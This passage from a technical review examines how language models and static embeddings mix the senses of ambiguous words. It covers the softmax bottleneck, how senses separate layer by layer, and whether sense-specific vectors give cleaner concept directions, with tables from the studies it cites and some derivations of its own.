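γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

which is the causal inner product of the two directions. The check therefore repeats the earlier result in another form.

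The study on LLaMA-3 has a similar weakness. It found that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is almost orthogonal to the vector for "animal". This was not the case when a random vector r replaced the "animal" vector. Lee and colleagues reply that r is nearly orthogonal to the "mammal" vector. The inner product of (mammal − r) and r is then about −‖r‖², so the contrast arises mostly because r is not zero.

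Large inner products are more informative than small ones. Under the ordinary dot product, Park and colleagues' direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it. In several lists of word pairs, the second word is probably rarer than the first, as with "begin" and "beginner", so many of the directions may include a difference in frequency. The overlaps were much smaller under the causal inner product, which whitens the space. But whitening only rescales the space, so any frequency component in the original directions would remain.

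### One vector per word and two-peaked predictions

Giving each word a single output vector also limits what a model can predict. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per word. If the rank of this table (the number of linearly independent rows) exceeds d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions, a softmax model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates this limit for language models in general.

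Chang and McCallum found a limit that adding dimensions does not remove. If the output vectors of four words form a parallelogram, so that γ(king) + γ(woman) = γ(queen) + γ(man), then in every context the scores of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as the scores of "queen" and "man". In their example, a jester must choose whether to bow first to a woman or a king, and the sentence stops just before naming his choice. A model should give high scores to "woman" and "king" and low scores to "queen" and "man", but no λ(x) can do this.

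Real words form only approximate parallelograms. Chang and McCallum extend the theorem to this case, and in their example the deviation has length at most 0.01. Real deviations are likely much larger. In the static vectors that Zhang and colleagues studied, the difference vectors of gender pairs had an average cosine of 0.5. Two unit vectors with that cosine differ by a vector of length one. With deviations of this size, the theorem would seldom rule out the right prediction, though that prediction might still be hard for a model to learn.

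To measure the difficulty, Chang and McCallum inserted two words from such a group of four into sentence templates and trained GPT-2 Small to predict which one came next, keeping the output vectors frozen. The two words were either at opposite corners of the parallelogram, like "king" and "woman", or at adjacent corners, like "king" and "queen". Chang and McCallum compared the usual softmax with a mixture of three softmaxes, which uses three context vectors. The table gives the perplexity, roughly the number of words among which the model spreads its probability, so lower is better.

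| Word group | Opposite corners, softmax | Opposite corners, mixture | Adjacent corners, softmax | Adjacent corners, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common countries and their capitals | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Family words | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

The results for capitals fit the theory well, since extra context vectors helped much more with opposite corners. They made little difference for family words, so something else must cause most of the difficulty there. The limit does little harm on ordinary web text, where Chang and McCallum's best alternative lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.29. The improvement was larger for text in other languages (5.0%) than for English (2.1%). Chang and McCallum suspect that GPT-2 learned its token vectors mostly from English contexts, which would also be a problem for the vector of "est".

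Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* that increasing a model's size reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They gave the jester sentence to GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters, and it assigned a probability of about 67% to "woman" but only a small one to "queen". In another example, the most likely word changed with the order in which the context listed the options. However, an uneven split between two acceptable words can have many causes, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

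The ambiguity in these experiments lies in the contexts, not in the words. The argument also works the other way round, because λ(x)·γ(y) treats both vectors alike. This extension is again derived here. The token "pain" belongs in English contexts about suffering and in French contexts about bread. If context embeddings simply add a part for the language to a part for the topic, then

λ(English, suffering) + λ(French, bread) = λ(English, bread) + λ(French, suffering)

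If "pain" scores 10 in both of the contexts where it belongs, its scores in the two wrong contexts add up to 20, whatever γ(pain) is. The model can still avoid mistakes by scoring "bread" and "douleur" higher than "pain" in those wrong contexts. But the more exactly concepts add up in the context embeddings, the less a single vector for "pain" can distinguish the contexts where it belongs from the wrong ones.

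Giving each word several output vectors would remove this restriction. Gao, Herold and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Kernel Functions in the Softmax Layer for Contextual Word Classification*, tried something similar by scoring words with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, which other researchers had designed to capture multiple meanings. Perplexity barely changed, from 46.8 to 46.7. But their formula adds the logarithms of the components, which gives a function with only one peak, so the experiment did not really test separate senses. With the usual softmax, the network could instead compute context embeddings in which language and topic are not simply added together.

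## How far context separates the senses inside a model

A researcher can also subtract the contextual vectors that a model computes for "king" and "queen" in a particular text, instead of their unembedding vectors. The playing-card senses may still affect the resulting direction, depending on the text before "king" and the layer the vectors come from.

### How context reaches a word

Every token enters the model as a fixed vector from a lookup table. Svozil (2026) notes in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that "bank" starts with the same vector near "loan" as near "river", but can end up with a different vector in each context.

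Each layer works by adding to the vector. An attention head compares the current position with the positions it can look at, gives each of them a weight, and adds information from them in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward network then adds something computed from the position's own vector. After any number of layers, the vector at position t is therefore

h_t = e(w_t) + everything the layers have added

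where e(w_t) is the input vector of the token at that position. It follows that if e(king) has a component for playing cards, this component stays in the sum unless a layer adds its negative. The layers can also add so much else that it hardly matters.

Most large language models process text from left to right, so the vector at each word can depend only on that word and the words before it. Because these models predict the next token, they use the last-layer vector at "king" to score candidates for the word after "king".

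| Where the vector comes from | Text it can use | What its last layer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the word | Everything before the word | The word |
| At the word | The same, plus the word | The word after it |
| At a later position | Everything up to there | The token after that position |
| At the end of the text | The whole text | The continuation |

The following consequences for subtraction are derived here from the architecture. Subtracting the vector at "king" from the vector at "queen" leaves e(queen) − e(king) in the result, along with any unintended senses in those two input vectors. Words later in the sentence cannot help settle the sense at either position. In the last layer, the difference mostly reflects which words tend to follow "queen" and "king", so it isn't a contextual version of γ(queen) − γ(king).

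The two texts can have the same token at a later position, such as "ruled" in "the queen ruled" and "the king ruled". The two input vectors then cancel exactly, so an unintended sense of "king" enters the difference only if attention has carried it there. A later position may also come after more words that clarify the sense. But attention has to carry the concept there too, and it can also carry any other differences between the texts.

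Vectors at later positions in a sentence seem to carry more information about ambiguity. *Trick or Neat* (2025) trained classifiers to tell from a single vector whether a sentence is ambiguous. Vectors from the first layer, which contain no context yet, were useless for this. At layer 6, the vector at the sentence's last noun gave an accuracy of 0.83 in Llama-3 and 0.93 in Gemma, and accuracy was higher still in later layers. Vectors at the first noun and the first verb gave only 0.60 to 0.69, and their accuracy stopped improving in the middle layers. This would be expected if those vectors contain no information from the rest of the sentence. However, the classifiers judged whole sentences, not the senses of single words.

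Averaging the vectors of all tokens, however, sometimes works better than using the vector at the last token. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with nearly the same words but a different meaning. The last token's vector did clearly worse than the average on one of two test sets, and the two were often about equal on the other.

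### Attention heads that find the cue

In "She liked the marinated lamb", "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that pass on such information. They used the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training, and 504 sentence pairs with contrasting phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses in each pair were. Rivière and Trott left out the ambiguous verbs in the original collection because their cues come after the verb, as in "broke the promise".

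One study measured disambiguation by how well the cosine distance between a model's two vectors for a word such as "lamb" explained the variation in human ratings. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the distance explained 15% of the variation. It explained 52% in the 410-million model and 60% in the best one, which had 6.9 billion. Agreement among the human raters corresponds to 64%.

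This ability rose sharply early in training, around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, after two to four billion tokens of text. In the smallest model, attention to the cue from two heads in layer 3 rose at about the same time. Nine more training runs with different random starting points showed the same timing, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others.

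A head that attends to "marinated" in "marinated lamb" may be attending to whatever word comes just before "lamb". Rivière and Trott checked this by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads in the smallest model then attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to the cue, "friendly". Neither head attended reliably to the cue when it was a verb or a noun. In the 410-million-parameter model, a few heads, several of them in the first six layers, attended to the cue in all these arrangements.

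Finally, the researchers overwrote the weights that determine what an attention head attends to. In the smallest model, disabling the two heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original performance than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the extra loss was less than one point, and there was none in the layer that best matched human ratings. The larger model has 384 heads, so others may perform the same function.

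These attention heads are a known route by which an earlier word can change the vector of an ambiguous one. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads are specific to ambiguity, because the heads may attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork". Attention to a cue also doesn't show that a head removes the other sense, since the head could add the meat sense to the vector of "lamb" and leave the animal sense unchanged.

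### Separation from layer to layer

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through all the layers of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-32B (64). For each model they had 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms, such as the two kinds of "bank", and 86 to 94 pairs with words whose related senses had drifted apart, such as "mouse" for the rodent and the computer device.

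They took the vector at the ambiguous word in each sentence and computed the cosine distance between the two, which is one minus the cosine. They also used the logit lens, which multiplies each layer's vector by the unembedding vectors, as if that layer were the last, to get a prediction for the next token. They compared the two sentences' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and has no upper limit.

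| Distance between the two uses of a homonym | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two uses were farthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late ones, though in Qwen the distance rose again in the last layer, to 0.50. The predictions, however, kept diverging into the late layers. In GPT-2, the mean KL divergence grew from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones. Some late values were infinite in the other two models, so Scott and colleagues compared ranks, which also increased up to the late layers. Related senses gave almost the same curves as homonyms. In GPT-2, their distances were 0.064 in the early layers, 0.188 in the middle layers and 0.153 in the late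 ones.

The discussion section's claim that predictions differ most where the distance is smallest is slightly overstated, since in GPT-2 the late distance is more than twice the early one. Still, a smaller distance together with more different predictions needs explaining. Late layers may add a large component that both uses share. Suppose each of two vectors is the sum of a shared part and its own part of length one, with all three parts perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.5 when the shared part has length one and 0.9 when it has length three, but the difference between the vectors is the same in both cases. Subtracting vectors may therefore lose less in the late layers than the cosines suggest, but confirming this would require the lengths of the differences, and the study reports cosines.

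In other measurements, the layer that best separates the senses varies by model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a cosine-based score that falls as senses separate. In LLaMA-2-13B, the score fell from 0.91 at the input to 0.26 at layer 10 of 40, then rose to 0.48 by layer 20. In Pythia-12B, the lowest listed value was 0.36, at layer 15 of 36. But in GPT-2 Small, the lowest value was 0.29 at the last layer, where the distances measured by Scott and colleagues had already shrunk. In BERT, which reads in both directions, the score reached 0.21.

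*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of a 32-layer Llama-2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8, a relative depth that agrees well with layer 10 of 40. Scott and colleagues also cite earlier work on homonyms in four model families, which found that the best layer varies by family. A layer between a fifth and a half of the way up is a reasonable choice for Llama models, but there is no general rule.

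### Controls, swaps and late cues

Two occurrences of a word can have different vectors for reasons other than sense. Scott and colleagues therefore compared the homonyms in Llama-3.2-3B with unambiguous words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances in early, middle and late layers were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 for the unambiguous words and 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 for the homonyms. In the middle layers, a randomly chosen distance for a homonym would exceed one for an unambiguous word about 95% of the time (calculated here from the reported effect size).

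This rules out word order as the main cause, but not wording, because the reordered sentences have the same words while the homonym sentences have different ones. To rule out wording, the comparison would also need one word used in the same sense in two differently worded sentences. Rivière and Trott's material includes such pairs, and the distances there tracked human ratings, so sense must account for a good part of the separation. Grammar can also contribute. Different words can follow "can" in "The soup can is empty" and "I can help you tomorrow" because it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second.

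A more serious problem is that in some sentences, like the one about the small light package, the words that show the sense come after the ambiguous word. At "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has processed only "The bank". The pair for "pen" is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The two sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so a left-to-right model must compute identical vectors there, and the distance between them is zero in every layer. The pair for "cast" has the same flaw ("They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing"). Both pairs are on the lists for all three models.

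They should not have passed the study's check, which required different next-token predictions for the two sentences. Perhaps the check used a later position. Either way, the assumption that the vector at the ambiguous word already reflects the relevant context is false for such sentences.

The overall pattern, a peak in the middle layers, probably still holds, because a pair with zero distance lowers the average in every layer and cannot produce that peak. But the size of the separation is harder to interpret. Pairs with no cue before the word lower it, and in a pair such as "The bank" and "I need to go to the bank", part of the distance reflects the amount of text before the word. Sentences that always put the cue before the word, like those of Rivière and Trott, would give a better estimate.

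In a second experiment, Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences with an ambiguous word in the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They used activation patching, copying the vector at the word from one sentence into the other at a given layer. They then let the model continue and counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from.

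| Share of top ten tokens matching the source (homonyms) | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

They take the late-layer values as causal evidence that the vectors still carry the distinction. That is true, but the result is nearly guaranteed if they read the predictions at the ambiguous word, as such complete swaps suggest. The model predicts the next token from only the last vector at that position, so swapping that vector must swap the prediction. The middle-layer values are more informative, because the remaining layers could still attend to "steep" or "local", yet the copied vector mostly determined the prediction. But that vector also carries everything else the model has computed at that position, including grammar,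 so the swap does not isolate the sense.

In a third experiment, they set one layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the separation was lost in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the separation, while zeroing a late layer removed only about 5 to 11%. In Llama, the distances never shrank by more than about 14%, but the differences between predictions almost vanished whichever layer they chose. They found no architectural reason for the contrast. Setting activations to zero is also imprecise, since it can remove information about the word itself along with its sense.

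### Ratings that do not match the vectors

In *Lost in Disambiguation* (2024), Capone, Auriemma and colleagues asked three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters to rate how similarly a word was used in two sentences. They compared the ratings with human ones and with the cosine similarity between the models' vectors for the word. In nearly all of the 236 sentence pairs, the word's senses were related. The table gives rank correlations, using vectors from the last layer.

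| | Model's ratings and human ratings | Vectors and human ratings | Model's ratings and its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

Averaging the last four layers did not help. A common explanation for such results is that all of a model's vectors point in similar directions, which makes cosines uninformative. That explanation fits Gemma, where random pairs of tokens had an average cosine of 0.75, but not Mistral, where the average was 0.14.

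Scott and colleagues see their own finding as the explanation, because the senses move closer together in the late layers that Capone and colleagues used. This can't be the full explanation, because the last layer of Pythia-410M matched human ratings best. It explained 52% of the variance in those ratings, which corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.72.

How Capone and colleagues obtained their vectors may matter more. In a left-to-right model, the second sentence cannot influence the first, so they had the model repeat both sentences before answering and took the vectors from the repetition. A model that is repeating a sentence can copy the next word from the prompt, so its last layers may make little use of the current word's sense. Comparing the vectors from the first reading with those from the repetition would test this conjecture. The near-zero correlations are therefore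 weak evidence about middle layers or ordinary reading.

### Is a contextual difference cleaner?

None of these studies subtracts the vectors of two different words, such as "queen" and "king", and measures how much of an unintended sense remains. The distances between two uses of the same word permit only a rough estimate, which is derived here. Suppose that the vector at an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of two perpendicular sense vectors of equal length. In a context for one sense, the other keeps a weight ε, and the intended sense has 1 − ε. If the situation is the same for both senses, a cosine distance d between the two uses means that

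ε = ½ (1 − √(d/(2 − d)))

A distance of 1 gives ε = 0, meaning the senses are fully separated, and a distance of 0 gives ε = 0.5. The last column below uses ε as the weight of the unintended sense in the earlier formula for pairs like "count" and "countess", where only the first word is ambiguous. The calculation again assumes that all vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other.

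| Model and layers | Distance d | Remaining weight ε | Cosine of the difference with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, middle | 0.215 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 Small, late | 0.167 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, middle | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, late | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, middle | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, late | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

For comparison, a fixed vector with equal shares of the two senses gives a cosine of 0.82, and an unembedding vector with both senses at full strength gives 0.71. On these figures, a contextual difference contains clearly less of the unintended sense than either vector, and taking it from a middle layer rather than a late one helps only slightly.

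The estimate of ε could be too high or too low. Anything else that two uses of a word share, such as its spelling, raises it, while differences in wording between the sentences lower it. Svozil also points out that a contextual vector need not be a weighted sum of sense vectors. He proposes testing for a component that all uses of a word share by fitting a direction on occurrences with known senses, then checking on new occurrences whether the component along it stays constant across senses. Controlling for the input vector would show whether this component is more than the identity of the word.

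The word's identity does persist. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover the input token from the vector at its position, in models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Recovery was easy in the first layers, hardest in roughly the middle half of the network, and somewhat easier again later. If an unintended sense from the input vector fades along with the word's identity, the middle layers are again the best place to subtract. But the same study found that the vectors also represented sentence meaning poorly at around 40 to 60% of the depth. A layer with little of the unintended sense may therefore also have less of the intended concept.

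A contextual difference probably contains less of an unintended sense than an unembedding difference does if the text makes the sense clear before the position where the researcher takes the vector, and if the vector comes from the lower-middle or middle layers. Without the first condition, there is little reason to expect an improvement. In the bare text "The king", for example, the model can use only how often "king" has each meaning.

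### Averaging brings the mixture back

Researchers often average a word's contextual vectors over many sentences, so that the peculiarities of each sentence cancel out. If the sentences are a random sample from a corpus, this undoes the separation. Suppose a word occurs N times, N_s of them in sense s, and h̄_s is the mean of its vectors in that sense. Then

(1/N) Σ_t h_t = Σ_s (N_s/N) h̄_s

Averaging a word's vectors over a random sample of its uses gives a mixture of the averages for each sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. This is the mixture in Arora and colleagues' Theorem 2, but here it requires no assumptions about how text is generated, because it only groups the terms of an average. It holds for every model and layer, however well the model separates the senses. "Countess" minus "count", computed from such averages, is therefore contaminated by the other senses of "count",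 just as it was with static vectors.

A researcher can choose the sentences but not the weights inside an unembedding vector. N_s/N is the share of each sense in the sample, so leaving out the unwanted uses changes it. If the senses are perfectly separated and the lengths and angles are the same as before, the cosine between the difference vector and the concept direction depends on the sample as follows.

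| Share of unwanted uses of "count" in the sample | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.998 |

A program that assigns the wrong sense to one sentence in twenty would therefore do almost no harm, provided its mistakes are not concentrated in one kind of text. But selecting sentences by sense cannot remove the traces of other senses that the model leaves in each vector. If every vector for "count" meaning a nobleman still contains the counting sense with a weight of 0.19, their mean does too, however many sentences the researcher averages.

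## Whether separate vectors for each sense give a cleaner direction

From about 2010, before large language models, researchers sorted an ambiguous word's occurrences by sense and gave the word several static vectors, one per sense. In the idealised formulas, this would solve the problem, because if the nobleman sense of "count" has its own vector m and "countess" has m + u, the difference is exactly u. In practice, a program has to find the senses, and the resulting vectors have to be accurate enough to subtract.

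### Three ways to make sense vectors

One way to get a separate vector for each sense is to cluster a word's contexts. *Generating Sense Embeddings for Syntactic and Semantic Analogy for Portuguese* (Rodrigues da Silva and Caseli, 2020) describes how Reisinger and Mooney did this in 2010. Their program averaged the vectors of the words around each occurrence, grouped these averages into clusters, and relabelled each occurrence with its cluster. Training on the relabelled text then gave one vector per cluster. This is close to Arora and colleagues' thought experiment, with a clustering program in place of a human reader. A later method, Multiple-Sense Skip-Gram (MSSG), clusters and trains at the same time, with a fixed number of senses per word. The method in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (Li and Jurafsky, 2015) lets the number vary. An occurrence is more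 likely to join a sense that is already common and fits the context, but it can also start a new sense.

Another way to get separate vectors is to tag each word with its part of speech before training, as Trask, Michalak and Liu (2015) did automatically in *SENSE2VEC*. With a single vector for "apple", the nearest neighbours were "iphone" and "ipad", and none of the top six was a fruit. With tags, the common noun was closest to "apples", "pear" and "peach", and the proper noun to "microsoft". But tags cannot separate senses that share a part of speech. The listed neighbours of the noun "bank", for example, all relate to finance rather than rivers. The monarch, the card and the chess piece are also all nouns, so this method would leave them mixed.

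A third way is to start from a dictionary's list of senses. For *SENSEMBED*, Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2015) used BabelNet, which merges WordNet with Wikipedia and other resources. They used a program to label the words in English Wikipedia with BabelNet senses and kept only the confident labels, which covered more than half of the content words. Then they ran word2vec on the result. *EDS-MEMBED* (2021) lists further variants, including one that computes starting vectors from WordNet's definitions. Arora and colleagues' discourse atoms differ from all of these because they are computed from existing vectors.

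A researcher using dictionary senses can look up the monarch sense of "king" and subtract its vector, but one using clusters has to guess from the neighbours what each vector stands for. Even with a dictionary, someone has to choose which sense to use. *Using Multi-Sense Vector Embeddings for Reverse Dictionaries* (2019) examined 275 words, of which 100 had several vectors and a meaning that matched one of them. The first vector listed was the right one in 53% of cases, and a random choice would have been right in 25%. Another 18 words had a meaning with no vector.

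### What a cleaner direction would mean

Sense vectors can improve the score on a task, the list of senses, or the concept direction, but improving one does not imply improving the others. A program can tag text more accurately even if the angle between "queen" minus "king" and the concept it is meant to capture stays the same. A good list of senses gives a cleaner direction only if someone picks the right senses and their vectors are accurate.

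Three measurements would test whether separate vectors for each sense give a cleaner direction. If they do, the differences between paired words should agree more with one another, the direction should predict pairs that were not used to compute it, and it should have less effect on other concepts.

*Analogies minus analogy test* proposes measuring agreement with the offset concentration score, which is the average cosine between the differences in a list. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.5 for ten gender pairs is this kind of score. A second measure compares the cosines between true differences with the cosines between differences from shuffled pairs. It equals 1 if the two sets of cosines don't overlap and 0.5 if they are indistinguishable. A list that pairs things with their colours could have a high concentration score but a low score on the second measure, because every difference still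 points from things to colours after shuffling.

The first two measurements can mislead because an unintended sense shared by all the pairs raises both. Separating the senses could lower both scores while improving the direction. Only the third measurement would show the improvement, for example if "calculate" no longer scored as male or female.

Separation also has a cost, because each sense vector comes from fewer occurrences. Iacobacci and colleagues found the intended sense of "orthodontist" only 70 times in their text, and its vector was too inaccurate to be close to "dentist". The formula for one ambiguous word gives a rough break-even point, again derived here. Let e be the squared length of the random error in the word's single vector, and suppose that the error shrinks in proportion to the number of occurrences. If the intended sense makes up a share p of them, its own vector has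 an error of e/p. With m and b of length one and at right angles, splitting removes contamination of squared length 2(1 − p)² and adds e(1 − p)/p. It helps if

e < 2p(1 − p)

For a word whose occurrences are divided evenly between two senses, the limit is 0.5. If 95% of the occurrences have the intended sense, the limit is 0.095, so using a separate vector for each sense helps only if the original vector was already quite accurate.

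None of the studies below compares the same concept direction before and after the words in its pairs are split by sense. Two come close. Iacobacci and colleagues subtract sense vectors but score something else, and a study of social bias scores sense vectors on a direction computed from unsplit words. All the studies use static vectors or small models such as BERT, and the most recent is the bias study, from 2022.

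### Better scores on language tasks

Li and Jurafsky noticed that a comparison can be unfair if the sense vectors add dimensions. One of their systems joined a word's 50-dimensional ordinary vector to a 50-dimensional sense vector, so they compared it with ordinary vectors of both 100 and 300 dimensions. The scores below are accuracies, except for the relatedness score, which is a correlation with human ratings.

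| Task | One vector, 100 | Word plus sense, 100 | p-value | One vector, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.031 | 0.954 |
| Relations between nouns | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.020 | 0.798 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.042 | 0.850 |
| Sentence relatedness, LSTM | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.170 | 0.850 |
| Finding names | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.310 | 0.882 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.375 | 0.774 |
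| Sentiment of phrases | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.401 | 0.854 |

(The gain printed beside the 0.778 implies 0.788, so one of the two figures is a misprint.)

Sense vectors helped significantly with tagging, relations and relatedness, but not with names or sentiment. Li and Jurafsky point out that the senses of a word like "good" or "bad" mostly express the same sentiment, so there is little to gain from separating them. The gain on relatedness was no longer significant with an LSTM, a network whose gates control what it keeps from the text. Li and Jurafsky suspect that such a network can extract the relevant part of a mixed vector. Using 300 dimensions instead of adding senses gave better results on every task except relatedness with the LSTM.

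We can infer little about directions from these results. The "sense" vector in the table is an average of the word's sense vectors, weighted by how probable each sense is in the sentence, so it still mixes senses. Also, a network that can filter out the irrelevant part of a vector has an advantage over plain subtraction, which keeps all of it.

Trask and colleagues tested their tagged vectors on dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. Errors fell by more than 8% on average across six languages. Both parsers in the comparison received the correct parts of speech as separate input, so the gain must come from the vectors and not from the tags alone. However, the test measured only parsing and did not involve differences between word vectors.

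### Random senses as a control

In *Coming to Your Senses*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) asked whether the reported gains from separate sense vectors had anything to do with meaning. Most of these gains were measured on word-similarity tests, in which people rate how similar the words in pairs such as "table" and "chair" are, and a program is scored on how well it reproduces the order of the ratings. Two common tests are WordSim-353 and SCWS. SCWS also gives a sentence containing each word.

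They first tested whether correct senses improve the scores, using OntoNotes, a collection of 1.5 million words with senses marked by hand, and Wikipedia text with pseudowords like those of Arora and colleagues. In every case, averaging over sense vectors did worse than using a single vector. The correlation on WordSim-353, multiplied by 100, fell from 44.7 to 41.3 with OntoNotes. On SCWS, it fell from 64.3 to 55.2 for randomly merged words, but only from 65.9 to 65.7 for words merged to resemble natural polysemy.

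Next they took two published methods, one by Li and Jurafsky and one by Mancini and colleagues that learns word and sense vectors together. They kept each method's sense labels but shuffled them among the occurrences, so the labels no longer had any connection with meaning. The table gives the gain of the sense average over the same model's single vector, calculated from their scores.

| Method and test | Gain with the method's senses | Gain with random senses |
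|---|---|---|
| Li and Jurafsky, WordSim-353 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Li and Jurafsky, SCWS | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Mancini and colleagues, WordSim-353 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Mancini and colleagues, SCWS | 4.9 | 2.8 |

Random senses did about as well in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, they gave slightly more than half the gain, so meaning may have contributed there. For Mancini and colleagues' method, shuffling also raised the single-vector score on WordSim-353 from 49.1 to 58.3, which makes the two columns less comparable for that method. In a simpler experiment with ordinary word2vec and random labels, the score rose on SCWS (65.7 to 67.3) but not on WordSim-353 (70.0 to 69.8).

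A control with random labels matters because splitting a word into senses changes several things at once. The word gets more vectors, each vector is computed from fewer occurrences, and the scoring rule has to combine the vectors or choose among them. Random labels cause the same changes without separating the senses. If they produce the same gain as sense labels, the gain is not evidence that the vectors represent senses.

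Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute the gain to measuring similarity on several samples of a word's uses. They argue that the average similarity between uses includes a covariance term that a comparison of two average vectors misses. This explanation seems incomplete, though their experimental result doesn't depend on it. If a_k and b_l are the sense vectors of two words, each scaled to length one, the average of a_k·b_l over all combinations equals the dot product of the two average vectors, with no covariance term (derived here). However, the more a word's vectors disagree, for whatever reason, the shorter their average is and the lower its similarity to other words.

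The same algebra applies to subtraction. If a researcher subtracts every sense vector of "king" from every sense vector of "queen" and averages the results, the result is the difference between the two words' average vectors, which still mixes in the playing-card senses of both words and the bee sense of "queen". Sense vectors can therefore help only if the researcher selects which senses to compare.

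Splitting a word's occurrences at random is a strong test of whether separate sense vectors give a cleaner concept direction. Each random part has the same expected mixture of senses as the whole, so the unwanted senses still contaminate the direction, and the random error grows. A random split should therefore make the direction slightly worse. If the direction appears to improve, the likely cause is selection. When both words in a pair have three vectors, the pair has nine possible differences, and choosing the ones that agree best raises the agreement even if the vectors differ only by chance.

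### Several vectors for one meaning

Clustering also tends to split a single meaning into several vectors, which Shi, Li and Hu (2017), in *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense*, call pseudo multi-sense. In one set of MSSG vectors, for example, "bear" has three. The first is near "bears", "snake" and "hoopoe", and the second is near "wolf", "bird" and "deer", so both seem to mean the animal. Only the third, near "afflict" and "promise", means something else. The comparison by Dubossarsky and colleagues is consistent with this. In the two models with reported gains, a word's sense vectors were more alike than the vectors of words known to be different.

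Splitting one sense of a word into two vectors does not affect Theorem 2, because any grouping of the word's uses gives a valid weighted sum. But when vectors are subtracted to get a concept direction, the split wastes data and leaves two candidates for the same sense, with no basis for choosing between them.

Shi and colleagues use WordNet to detect duplicates, which are vectors of the same word that represent one meaning. From each vector's nearest neighbours, they find the five most probable subject areas and the five most probable broader categories. Two vectors of a word count as duplicates if they share more than five of these ten. Shi and colleagues then fit a single matrix that moves duplicates closer together, and apply it to every vector in the vocabulary.

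They tested the corrected vectors on 19,544 analogy questions. When they moved duplicates towards their mean, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points for all five sets of vectors, on questions about both meaning and grammar. For the 300-dimensional MSSG vectors, it rose from 92.0% to 93.1% on meaning and from 93.3% to 94.5% on grammar.

This is closer to a test of directions than a similarity rating is, because it uses differences between vectors. But an answer counted as correct if any combination of senses worked, and with three vectors for each word, each question has 27 combinations. The matrix is also the same for every word, so it cannot remove a sense that doesn't belong from one particular vector. Like whitening, it stretches some directions and shrinks others, and it may shrink those in which vectors vary by chance. A matrix fitted to randomly split words might do the same,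 but Shi and colleagues did not try fitting one.

### Subtracting one sense from another

Rodrigues da Silva and Caseli compared ordinary vectors with two kinds of sense vector on Portuguese analogies. They trained all the vectors, each with 300 dimensions, on the same 1.4 billion words of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Brazilian Portuguese.

| Vectors | Grammar | Meaning |
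|---|---|---|
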